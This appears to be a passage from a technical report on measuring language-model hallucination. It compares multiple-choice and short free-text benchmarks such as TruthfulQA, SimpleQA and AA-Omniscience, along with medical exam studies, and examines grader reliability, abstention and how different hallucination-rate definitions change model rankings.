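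TruthfulQA was originally a free-text test in which "No comment" and "I don't know" counted as truthful. Lin and colleagues separately recorded whether each answer was informative, and the two scores together show how much abstention can matter. With its default prompt, GPT-3 answered 20% of the questions truthfully, and 18% both truthfully and informatively. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the first figure rose to 58% but the second to only 21%. False answers fell from 80% to 42%, mostly because true but uninformative answers rose from about 2% to 37%.

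A multiple-choice version can't record such a reply unless it is among the options. TruthfulQA has two multiple-choice scores:

- **MC1** pairs one true answer with four or five false ones and counts the question as correct if the model gives the true answer the highest probability.
- **MC2** adds up the probabilities of all the true reference answers and divides by the total for the true and false ones.

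The original procedure scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options or eliminate any. Myths that people often repeat have an advantage under this scoring because they are more probable as text than true answers that few people write down. Most models scored below chance, and Lin and colleagues found that larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. A score below chance is good evidence that misconceptions influenced the model, but it doesn't measure how often the model would have stated them to a user.

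Later testers often showed models all the MC1 options at once and asked them to choose one, which creates the opposite problem. Several of the false options may be paraphrases of each other, so a model can do well by choosing the odd one out. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the test's creators introduced a version with one true and one false option. They took the higher scores on this version as a sign that models weren't choosing the odd one out in the old version. This is weak evidence, because random guessing gives 50% with two options and about 20% with five.

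The new version also contains clues to the correct answers. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical classifier that separates its true answers from its false ones without seeing the question, using six features such as answer length and the number of negations. The same questions have therefore produced below-chance scores under one procedure and scores that could be inflated under another.

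### Wrong keys and missing information

A model can also be marked wrong for a good answer because of an error in the answer key. Lin and colleagues asked an outside checker to choose between a true and a false answer for each of 100 of their questions, and the checker disagreed with the key on 7. A second person answered 250 questions with access to the internet, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that some of the disagreements were mistakes by the outsiders, who had little time, so the true share of errors in the key may be lower.

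Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 6% of questions and a model answers 4% of questions incorrectly. Its measured error rate will be nearly 10%, and more than half of that will come from errors in the key.

Some answer keys are debatable rather than plainly wrong. One TruthfulQA item asks for people "from America" who won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The key accepts Richard Feynman and Albert Michelson, but Llama 3 8B Instruct chose Feynman and Enrico Fermi. Michelson was born in Prussia but came to the United States as a child, while Fermi was born in Italy and became a US citizen after winning his prize. The key is therefore defensible, but choosing Fermi is hardly a fabrication.

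Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that some questions in Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination, refer to images the dataset doesn't contain. One describes a seven-year-old girl with a fever and a rash and asks for the most likely diagnosis, which depends heavily on what the rash looks like. The answer key gives Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a rare and dangerous skin reaction. The model chose an atypical form of hand, foot and mouth disease, which is more common in children. A careful model could have asked for the picture in free text, but here it could only choose a letter, so its wrong answer looks like a false belief about medicine.

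### Answers that change with the prompt

A wrong answer that changes when the options are reordered is poor evidence of a false belief. Ganesh and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 16 open models and eight multiple-choice tests. The models were released between 2021 and 2024 and have up to 30 billion parameters, so they are small and old by current standards.

For each test, the researchers changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, then recorded every choice. They use the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases where prompts with about the same overall accuracy lead to different answers on individual questions. They measure it by *ambiguity*, the share of questions on which at least two prompts produce different choices.

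| Test | What changed | Versions | Accuracy across models | Ambiguity across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of the solved examples | 50 | 20–39% | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (continuing Wikipedia text) | Wording of the passage | 10 | 30–53% | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT | Order of the options | 20 | 28–40% | 31–70% |

This instability was barely visible in the overall scores. On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both averaged about 35%, and neither score varied much between versions. But Llama 2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions, and Llama 3 did so on 31%.

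Ambiguity is a strict measure, since one different choice across 20 versions of the prompt is enough to count. Ganesh and colleagues therefore calculated, for each question, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts would produce the same answer. They call an answer consistent if this probability is at least 0.8. A model that chooses one option 18 times and another twice just passes, while a split of 17 to 3 fails. This gives three groups: consistently correct answers, consistent errors and unstable answers, which may be right or wrong depending on the prompt.

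Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent across different orderings of the options, as one would expect from a test of common myths. Med-HALT had many more unstable answers, especially on questions with numerical options. Asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose 1, 2, 3 and 4 under different orderings. The model was apparently guessing, and it gave specific wrong numbers because the test required a choice.

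Ganesh and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores understate the harm from hallucination, because many correct answers are unstable too. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models with accuracies of roughly 25% to 30% gave consistently correct answers to only 15% to 20% of the questions. Their conclusion makes sense for a user who needs dependable answers, but it doesn't show that the models would have invented as many answers in free text. The study gave them no general way to abstain, so a model that chose an unstable wrong letter might otherwise have fabricated an answer or said "I don't know".

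Larger changes of wording can also move the overall score. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, had GPT-4o rewrite questions in five styles before answering them. Its accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA was 80.7% with the original wording, 83.4% with simplified questions and 67.9% with questions expanded to include more detail. Its error rate therefore ranged from about 17% to 32%, depending on the style. Expansion may have changed the meaning of some questions, in which case the answer key no longer fits and the rewriting caused the error.

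### Closed questions for research agents

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six research agents, which search the web in many steps and write up the results. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks, half open-ended ones that call for a report and half closed ones that call for a short, exact answer. The closed tasks drew more severe hallucination on most measures, including fabrication, which might seem to extend the case against restricted answers. The main exception was citing a source that doesn't support the claim, which was more common in the open tasks because long reports contain many citations.

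This only weakly supports the idea that multiple choice exaggerates fabrication, because none of the closed tasks lists answer options and agents can reply that they found no answer. That reply is correct for 25 of the 50 closed tasks, where the researchers altered a detail to make the question unanswerable.

The open and closed tasks also use different questions. The other 25 closed tasks come from BrowseComp, a collection of very hard search problems, and Zhan and colleagues attribute the higher rates to its difficulty. They chose the original tasks by running two other agents on a larger pool and keeping the tasks that produced the most hallucination. Several of their measures cover ignored evidence or neglected instructions, which are failures of research but not necessarily false statements. To isolate the effect of format, they would have needed to ask the same questions in both forms.

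The unanswerable tasks are more useful here because they show how often each agent declines when there is no correct answer to find. An agent counted as right if it declined in either of two runs. The rates were 0% for Gemini, 8% for Grok, 28% for OpenAI's agent, 32% for Perplexity, 72% for Qwen and 80% for Salesforce. These figures are rough because there were only 25 tasks, but they again fall on both sides of the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. Qwen and Salesforce also got none of the 25 answerable closed tasks right, so their high rates reflect a general tendency to decline more than good judgement about when to decline.

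### What a forced choice can reveal

Letting a model avoid the question also has a drawback, because a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful under the rule that Lin and colleagues used. GPT-3 made far fewer false statements with the more truthful prompt, but its share of true and informative answers rose by only about three percentage points. It may still have favoured many of the same myths without stating them, and might have stated them if a user had later pressed it for a definite answer.

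Multiple-choice questions can reveal when a model consistently prefers a wrong answer. In one Med-HALT question, a pregnant woman is tested for Lyme disease because of her symptoms. Llama 3 8B Instruct repeatedly chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, over the correct answer, amoxicillin, even when Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options. The related base model, Llama 3 8B, could make the same error, but its answer changed with the order of the options. A single run would have scored the two errors the same, although only the Instruct model's looks like a stable and dangerous preference. A vague free-text answer recommending "a suitable antibiotic" would have hidden that preference.

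Even a consistent wrong choice may depend on seeing the options. On one *LongAudioSpan* question, which asked for a summary of a recording, all five models answered correctly in free text, but four of them chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options.

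## Short free-text answers graded against a reference

A short-answer test removes the options, so it can record both invented answers and abstentions. It usually goes like this:

1. Testers write a question with one exact answer and keep that answer as the reference.
2. They give the model the question without options. Some also tell it to decline if it doesn't know.
3. The model writes a short answer or declines.
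4. A grader model receives the question, the reference and the reply, and labels the reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The grader doesn't need to know the subject, because it only has to compare the model's answer with the reference. But the hallucination rate depends on which questions the testers kept, how they told the grader to treat doubtful replies, and what they divided the number of wrong answers by.

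### SimpleQA

By 2024, older sets of short questions such as TriviaQA had become too easy for language models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a harder set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI. One of its questions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Later tests have reused much of SimpleQA's design.

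The question writers had to write questions with only one possible answer. They couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched.

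The questions also had to be hard. Each writer saw four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong.

To find out how many flaws remained, the researchers had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The grader model marked 56 of those answers incorrect, for several different reasons:

- 15 answers were right, and the grader had made a mistake.
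- 13 were the third person's own errors, such as giving only the year when the question asked for the month and year.
- 28 pointed to problems with the questions or references. For example, an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in two different years.

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are flawed. The third person appeared to be wrong 5.6% of the time but was at fault only 1.3% of the time.

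SimpleQA has three grades and no label for partly correct answers. The best of the eight models in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% of the questions right. Researchers were still using the test in October 2026. *Cortex* (2026), a study of moving information from a model's prompt into its parameters, used it then with a rewritten grader prompt.

### How AA-Omniscience works

SimpleQA mostly tests general knowledge, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of its questions. AA-Omniscience, the source of the coke question, applies the same method to specialised fields. Jackson and colleagues at the model-testing company Artificial Analysis released it in November 2025. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined area for science, engineering and mathematics.

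An agent running GPT-5 turned facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, into questions with short, exact answers. It then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular source text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than Python.

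The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Jackson and colleagues tested them on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. They warn that the wording may suit models from the GPT-5 family, because GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions.

Models take the test without documents or web access. The prompt instructs them to give just the answer, and states that saying they don't know or need more context is better than getting it wrong. People rarely add such a warning to ordinary questions, so models may abstain less in everyday use.

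The grader sorts the replies into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Jackson and colleagues then calculate three scores:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, and partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch. The model that abstained most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

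The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. If we ignore partly correct answers and lucky guesses, it equals 1 − a, where a is the abstention rate on unknown questions from the previous section.

### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. Its index is 10. A paper could report its hallucination rate as 30% (wrong answers out of all questions), 43% (out of the 70 it attempted) or 50% (out of the 60 it didn't get right).

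The choice can even change which of two models looks better. This table recalculates the rates for two models from the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Worked example | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30% | 20% | 61% |
| Attempted questions | 43% | 79% | 61% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 50% | 21% | 98% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, declined 75% of the questions and got only 5% right. Most of the answers it did give were wrong, and its error rate on attempted questions was higher than GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions and gave about three times as many false answers. The error rate on attempted questions indicates how far to trust an answer from the model, while the error rate on all questions shows how many false answers a user would receive over the whole set.

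SimpleQA's summary score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0 and GPT-4o scored 38.4. The scores are close even though Sonnet got 36% of the questions wrong and GPT-4o got 61% wrong.

The AA-Omniscience rate can be just as misleading. A model with 80 correct answers, 10 wrong answers and 10 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 50%. A model with 20 correct answers, 40 wrong answers and 40 abstentions has the same rate, although it gives four times as many false answers. The share of all questions answered wrongly equals the published rate multiplied by one minus the accuracy.

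An advantage of this denominator is that the published hallucination rate depends less on how many easy questions a test contains. If the testers remove 20 easy questions that the model in the worked example got right, its wrong answers rise from 30% to 37.5% of all questions and from 43% to 60% of attempts. Its index falls from 10 to −12.5, although none of its answers have changed. The published hallucination rate stays at 50%, because its denominator excludes questions the model got right. The rate can still change if models guess more or less often on the remaining questions.

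### Scores from November 2025 to version 1.1

At launch, only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, meaning the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

The best model also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, while Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Among models whose size is public, larger ones were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

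bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (April 2026) reported an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5 and called its hallucination rate of 86% "shockingly high". This rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. GPT-5.5's rate was slightly higher than GPT-5's, but it had the right answer much more often, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 49% for GPT-5.

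Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. It also renamed the index the Net Score.

Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 48 when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1. The evaluator's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, now ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

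The table shows old and new results side by side. Figures marked with an asterisk come from rearranging the formulas, so rounding in the published scores could shift them by a point or more.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49%* |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39%* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 48% | 31%* |
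| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22%* |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69%* | 22%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59%* | 11% | 5%* |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 both answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Haiku answered few correctly and declined to answer most, while Fable answered most correctly and got most of the rest wrong instead of declining. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the results page, at 4%. It is not among the top three by Net Score, so the formulas imply that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

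Artificial Analysis cautions that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Jackson and colleagues originally graded answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then switched to a newer Gemini model when Google withdrew 2.5 Flash, and Artificial Analysis moved to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Models scored two points lower on average on version 1.1 than on version 1, so easier questions do not explain the top score's rise from 4.8 to 54. The best models know more of these facts, and some have also become much better at declining to answer.

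If models guess blindly among four options, the break-even abstention rate is 25%, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of roughly 75%. A multiple-choice test would therefore overstate fabrication by Gemini 4 Carbon and understate it for GPT-5.5.

### Answer matching and agreement with people

Grading against a reference works only if the grader model can tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. Chandak and colleagues tested answer matching more fully in July 2025. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions and asked a model to answer in its own words. They then gave a second model the question and asked it to compare the reply with the correct option.

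Grading an answer against a reference is easier than grading without one, because a grader with no reference has to work out the right answer itself. If it shares the tested model's misconception, it may accept a false answer.

Chandak and colleagues first compared the methods on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A rule-based program can check these answers, which gives a reliable standard for comparison. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

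π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if two graders each mark half the answers correct and agree on 90% of them, π is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
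| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 grading without a reference | 0.72 |
| Showing each option separately and asking if it is correct | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The small model with a reference did much better than a model almost 400 times its size without one. In 85% of the disagreements under multiple choice, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer on its own.

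Showing the options separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. This method often misjudged individual questions, but the errors in each direction roughly cancelled out. A test can therefore give a realistic overall score without reliably showing which facts a model knows.

Mathematics answers are easier to grade against a reference because they are numbers or formulas. To test grading on answers in ordinary language, the researchers used questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. They graded 800 model replies by hand, using web searches and calculators and spending over a minute on each. The best grader models agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Graders without a reference matched the human grades less closely, mostly because they accepted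 wrong answers, and multiple-choice scoring matched them least.

The human graders in this study also marked replies against the reference, because few of them could have been experts in every subject. The result therefore shows that grader models can compare answers about as well as people can, but it doesn't show that the references are correct.

Removing the answer options also changed the models' ranking. On MMLU-Pro, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 fell considerably, as did Google's Gemma 3 27B. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell. Some commercial chat models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, perhaps because their developers had trained them mainly for conversation. The new ranking stayed much the same whichever of three models graded the answers, and the researchers saw no sign that graders favoured their own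 answers.

Answer matching alone doesn't measure fabrication, because it counts both "I don't know" and an invented answer as failures. To tell them apart, testers need a separate grade for abstentions, as in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

### Strict and lenient graders

Grading rules differ most on answers that express doubt. Suppose a model answers the coke question with "I don't know, but it could be 28.0." Under the original SimpleQA rules this is incorrect, because a false statement counts against the model even if it is hedged. Under the AA-Omniscience rules it is probably not attempted. Their instructions give the example of a model that says it doesn't know who devised a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This answer is graded as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct.

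*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a grader prompt that counts even random guesses as attempts and has the grader ignore how the answer is worded. Under this prompt, the coke reply would be graded incorrect. The grader in *Cortex* has much shorter instructions, and the coke reply fits two of its grades because it gives a wrong value and also admits not knowing.

If 10 of the 30 wrong answers in the worked example were hedged guesses like this one, a lenient grader would count them as "not attempted", and the published hallucination rate would fall from 50% to 33%. The AA-Omniscience rule is closer to this report's definition of hallucination, which excludes open admissions of doubt. The SimpleQA rule is stricter about false content, but it also gives full credit for a hedged answer that is correct.

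Numerical answers are similarly hard to grade. If the reference is "120k", the SimpleQA rules mark "100k" incorrect but "around 100k" not attempted, so adding one vague word can get a wrong answer counted as an abstention. The AA-Omniscience instructions are not fully consistent either. They accept "100.2 million" as correct for a reference of 100 million, but grade "28.1 million" as only partly correct for a reference of 28 million, for having more detail than necessary.

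### What the short-answer format misses

Requiring a single correct answer excludes many questions that professionals ask. An engineer choosing a material for a pump may have several sound options, and a doctor may have several reasonable treatments. If the reference contains only one of them, a grader may mark the others wrong. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their question set when they kept only questions that had one right answer and were specific enough to answer without answer choices. The remaining questions leaned towards science and engineering. Where several answers are acceptable, the researchers suggest supplying a list, but this only works if the testers can think of them all.

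As with TruthfulQA, the choice of hard questions limits what we can conclude from the scores. SimpleQA's questions were selected because GPT-4 models got them wrong, but Anthropic's models also scored low, which suggests that the questions weren't difficult only for OpenAI's models. Jackson and colleagues warn that their comparisons of reliability may not hold on questions of a different difficulty. The scores also don't measure how often a model would be wrong if it could search the web and, for example, look up the figure for coke in a table of fuel values.

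Other errors appear only when a model writes at greater length. A model might correctly answer "24.8" and still recommend ordering the wrong amount of coke when a plant manager asks for advice. AA-Omniscience would miss this error because its prompt asks for only the answer. Wei and colleagues say it is an open question whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones.

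Grading against a reference can also miss errors in a reply's extra details. In one example from the SimpleQA grading instructions, a reply names Barack Obama's daughters and gives their dates of birth. It counts as correct because it includes both names and doesn't contradict the reference. If one of the dates were wrong, the reply could still pass, because the reference contains no dates. The grader would need evidence for each claim in the reply to catch that error.

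## The same questions with and without options

To isolate the effect of format, researchers have to give the same models the same questions with and without the options. If a model scored 90% on a multiple-choice exam and 40% on AA-Omniscience, the gap would be weak evidence about the effect of format, because the questions differ too. Most studies that use the same questions in both formats are in medicine, where exams supply thousands of multiple-choice questions with answer keys.

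### Twelve models on medical exam questions

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 2,576 questions from three sets. MedQA supplied 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, most of them about a single patient. MedMCQA supplied 1,000 shorter factual questions from Indian entrance exams, and MedBullets supplied 303 cases written for exam preparation. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each free-text answer with the text of the correct option and marked it right or wrong.

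Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Each of the twelve models lost between 24 and 40 percentage points. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop (points) | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 70% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 74% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 73% |
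| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 69% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 65% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 47% |

The last column divides the drop in accuracy by the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly without options. If the model still correctly answers every question it got right without options, this ratio is g, the share of the remaining questions it guesses correctly. Random guessing would give 25%.

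GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, but it failed only 34% of the questions without options and so had fewer to recover. With the options, it recovered 70% of those failures. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger drop but recovered only 47% of its failures. Models that did better without the options were generally also better at using them.

Lucky guesses explain less than half of the average drop. If the models had guessed blindly on every question they failed in free text, their mean score would have risen from 50.9% to about 63%. The other 19 points must come from eliminating wrong options, recognising the right one or some other difference between the two conditions.

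One such difference is how much the models wrote. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question in multiple choice, counting both the prompt and the reply, but only about 180 without the options. Part of this gap comes from a fourth set of questions with long passages, which the researchers used only in multiple choice. Even so, 180 tokens leave little room for reasoning once the question is included. The three models with the largest drops (the two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B) also had the largest falls in token use, about 90% each.

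The MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, lost the most points without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models depend more on the options. But less reasoning could also explain the result, and on MedBullets alone MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, the same as the average model.

Larger models' lead over smaller ones also grew, from 10.1 points with the options to 13.4 without them, and it grew for all six developers. This matters to hospitals that must keep patient data on their own machines and so can run only smaller models. However, the gap narrowed when measured as a ratio of errors. Smaller models made about 1.8 times as many errors as larger ones with the options, but only 1.3 times as many without them. Large models scored so close to 100% in multiple choice that there was little room for a wide gap in points.

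### Rebuilding a question from its options

These exam questions are public, so models may have been trained on them and memorised the correct options. To look for signs of memorisation, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the missing question. The grader decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3%.

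Every model was more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct. With the options, average accuracy was 88.4% on these questions and 81.0% on the others. Without the options, it was 62.9% and 48.4%.

A successful reconstruction doesn't prove that the model remembered the question, because the options may reveal the topic. Balepur and colleagues found that models can sometimes infer a hidden question from its options. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

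The researchers also gave the models the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest, sometimes naming the dataset. The models came close to the original wording in only 14 of 4,320 attempts, and naming the dataset barely changed the average similarity of their completions to the originals. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the questions word for word, although they could still remember the facts needed to answer them.

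Familiarity doesn't explain the effect of format either. Removing the options lowered scores by about 26 points on the questions that models could reconstruct and by about 33 points on those they couldn't.

### Why other studies found smaller drops

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models 1,035 medical cases and asked for a diagnosis in two formats. The final request either listed possible diagnoses or asked the model to name one itself. In both formats, the model received the symptoms and test results in the same order over several turns of a conversation. Only the multiple-choice instructions told the model to wait while the findings were still arriving.

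*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the latest BBC reporting in six languages. The main study used five-option questions, but the researchers also asked one day's questions both with and without options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Three grader models marked the free-text answers separately.

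| Questions | Models | With options | Without options | Drop (points) | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 12 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 64% |
| Diagnosis | 7 | 76.9% | 57.0% | 19.9 | 46% |
| Recent news | 6 | 86.9% | 70–71% | 16–17 | 55% |

Removing the options lowers accuracy about half as much on the news questions as on medical exams, partly because the chatbots had fewer wrong answers for the options to correct. They could find many answers by searching, so they depended less on what they had learned in training. On the English questions in the main study, turning off web search lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 points.

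The two medical studies are harder to reconcile because they share some models and question sets. MedGemma 27B's score fell from 92.0% to 56.1% on MedQA in *From Small to Large*, but only from 75.3% to 64.2% on the MedQA cases that Fang and colleagues used.

The instructions may account for much of this difference. In *ROUNDS*, the multiple-choice prompt banned explanations, while the free-text prompt allowed a brief one. In the other study, MedGemma wrote far more when it had the options. It therefore had more room to reason in free text in *ROUNDS* and in multiple choice in the other study, which would shrink the first drop and enlarge the second. GPT-OSS 20B was also tested in both studies and lost similar amounts on MedQA, 23 and 28 points. It can reason before giving its visible answer, so a ban on explanations may affect it less.

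This comparison also weakens the claim that medical models depend more on the options. In *ROUNDS*, the four medical models lost an average of about 17 points and the three general models about 23, with the five question sets weighted by size.

### Questions that need their options

The two studies' results differ most on MedMCQA. It had the largest drop of the three sets in *From Small to Large*, at 35.6 points, but the smallest of the five in *ROUNDS*, at 14.1. This is probably because *ROUNDS* used only 174 MedMCQA questions, all about diagnosis. A question asking for the most likely diagnosis makes sense without a list of options, unlike many other exam questions.

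One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth. Without the options, a model could reply with any true fact about the tooth, but the grader compares the reply with the one in the answer key. Another asks, "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" The key is CRISPR, and the grader accepted "CRISPR-Cas9" from GPT-OSS 20B. A model that named TALENs, another gene-editing tool, would have answered correctly without matching the key.

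Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from all 2,576 questions without first discarding the questions that depended on them. When Chandak and colleagues did this filtering, they lost more than half of their questions. Some of the 31-point drop therefore probably comes from questions that no longer had one right answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal would need to repeat the comparison on a filtered set to measure how much.

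Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, used a pattern-matching program to find exam questions that someone could answer without the options. Medical experts then reviewed a sample of questions and model answers, and still rejected 167 of 1,200 items because the question was unclear or invalid.

The best of their 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, answered 63% of the open-ended questions correctly, averaged over seven exams. The paper's headline drops for this model, 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish, measure something else. They come from three changes to other questions that still showed the model options or statements:

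- Some questions originally offered ready-made combinations, such as "statements 1 and 3". The model now had to list every true statement itself, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong.
- Some had options such as "answers C and D are correct". The researchers removed these and asked the model to select all the correct answers.
- In others, they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct".

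These changes make lucky guesses less likely and the task harder, but they don't test whether a model can produce an answer without being given options.

### How graders change the size of the drop

An unreliable grader can change the measured drop. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked a veterinarian with relevant medical training to check 50 of the grader's decisions. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and called the other borderline because the model's answer was DNA damage in general, while the answer key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA.

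The sample included 25 answers that the grader had marked wrong, and the veterinarian agreed with the grader on all 25. With a sample this small, up to about 12% of all the answers marked wrong could be right, and correcting them would add about 6 points to the models' free-text accuracy. Strict grading therefore can't explain most of the 31-point drop. However, the veterinarian was checking answers against the key, so where a question has several right answers, a correct one could still have been marked wrong.

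The grader in *ROUNDS* was more lenient. A program first tried to match the wording of each diagnosis to one of the original options. If that failed, GPT-5-mini looked for an option with the same meaning, without being told which option was correct. Two resident physicians reviewed a sample of its decisions and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. Most of the rest paired the diagnosis with a related one, such as an associated condition.

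Average free-text accuracy was 35% when the program marked the answers alone and 57% when GPT-5-mini helped. If only 68.7% of the additional matches were valid, the true figure would be about 50%. The drop could be 20, 27 or 42 points, depending on how strictly the researchers mark the same answers.

Other studies found errors in both directions. The grader in the Polish study accepted 270 of 743 answers, while the medical experts accepted 220. The experts sometimes rejected an answer for a mistake in unnecessary detail, and the grader tended to miss such mistakes.

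*ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) tested models on electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. A human expert checked a sample of answers from two models and accepted all those the grader had marked correct and nearly half of those it had marked wrong.

In the news study, all three grader models agreed on 94.7% of the answers, so the 16-to-17-point drop depends less on any one grader. But Suzgun and colleagues did not have people check the grades, so the models could have made the same mistakes.

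### Wrong answers and abstentions

A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself mean that models fabricate more, because abstentions lower the score too. *From Small to Large* records only right and wrong, so we can't tell how many failures were abstentions. The Polish grading is also binary, and the news comparison reports only the share of correct answers.

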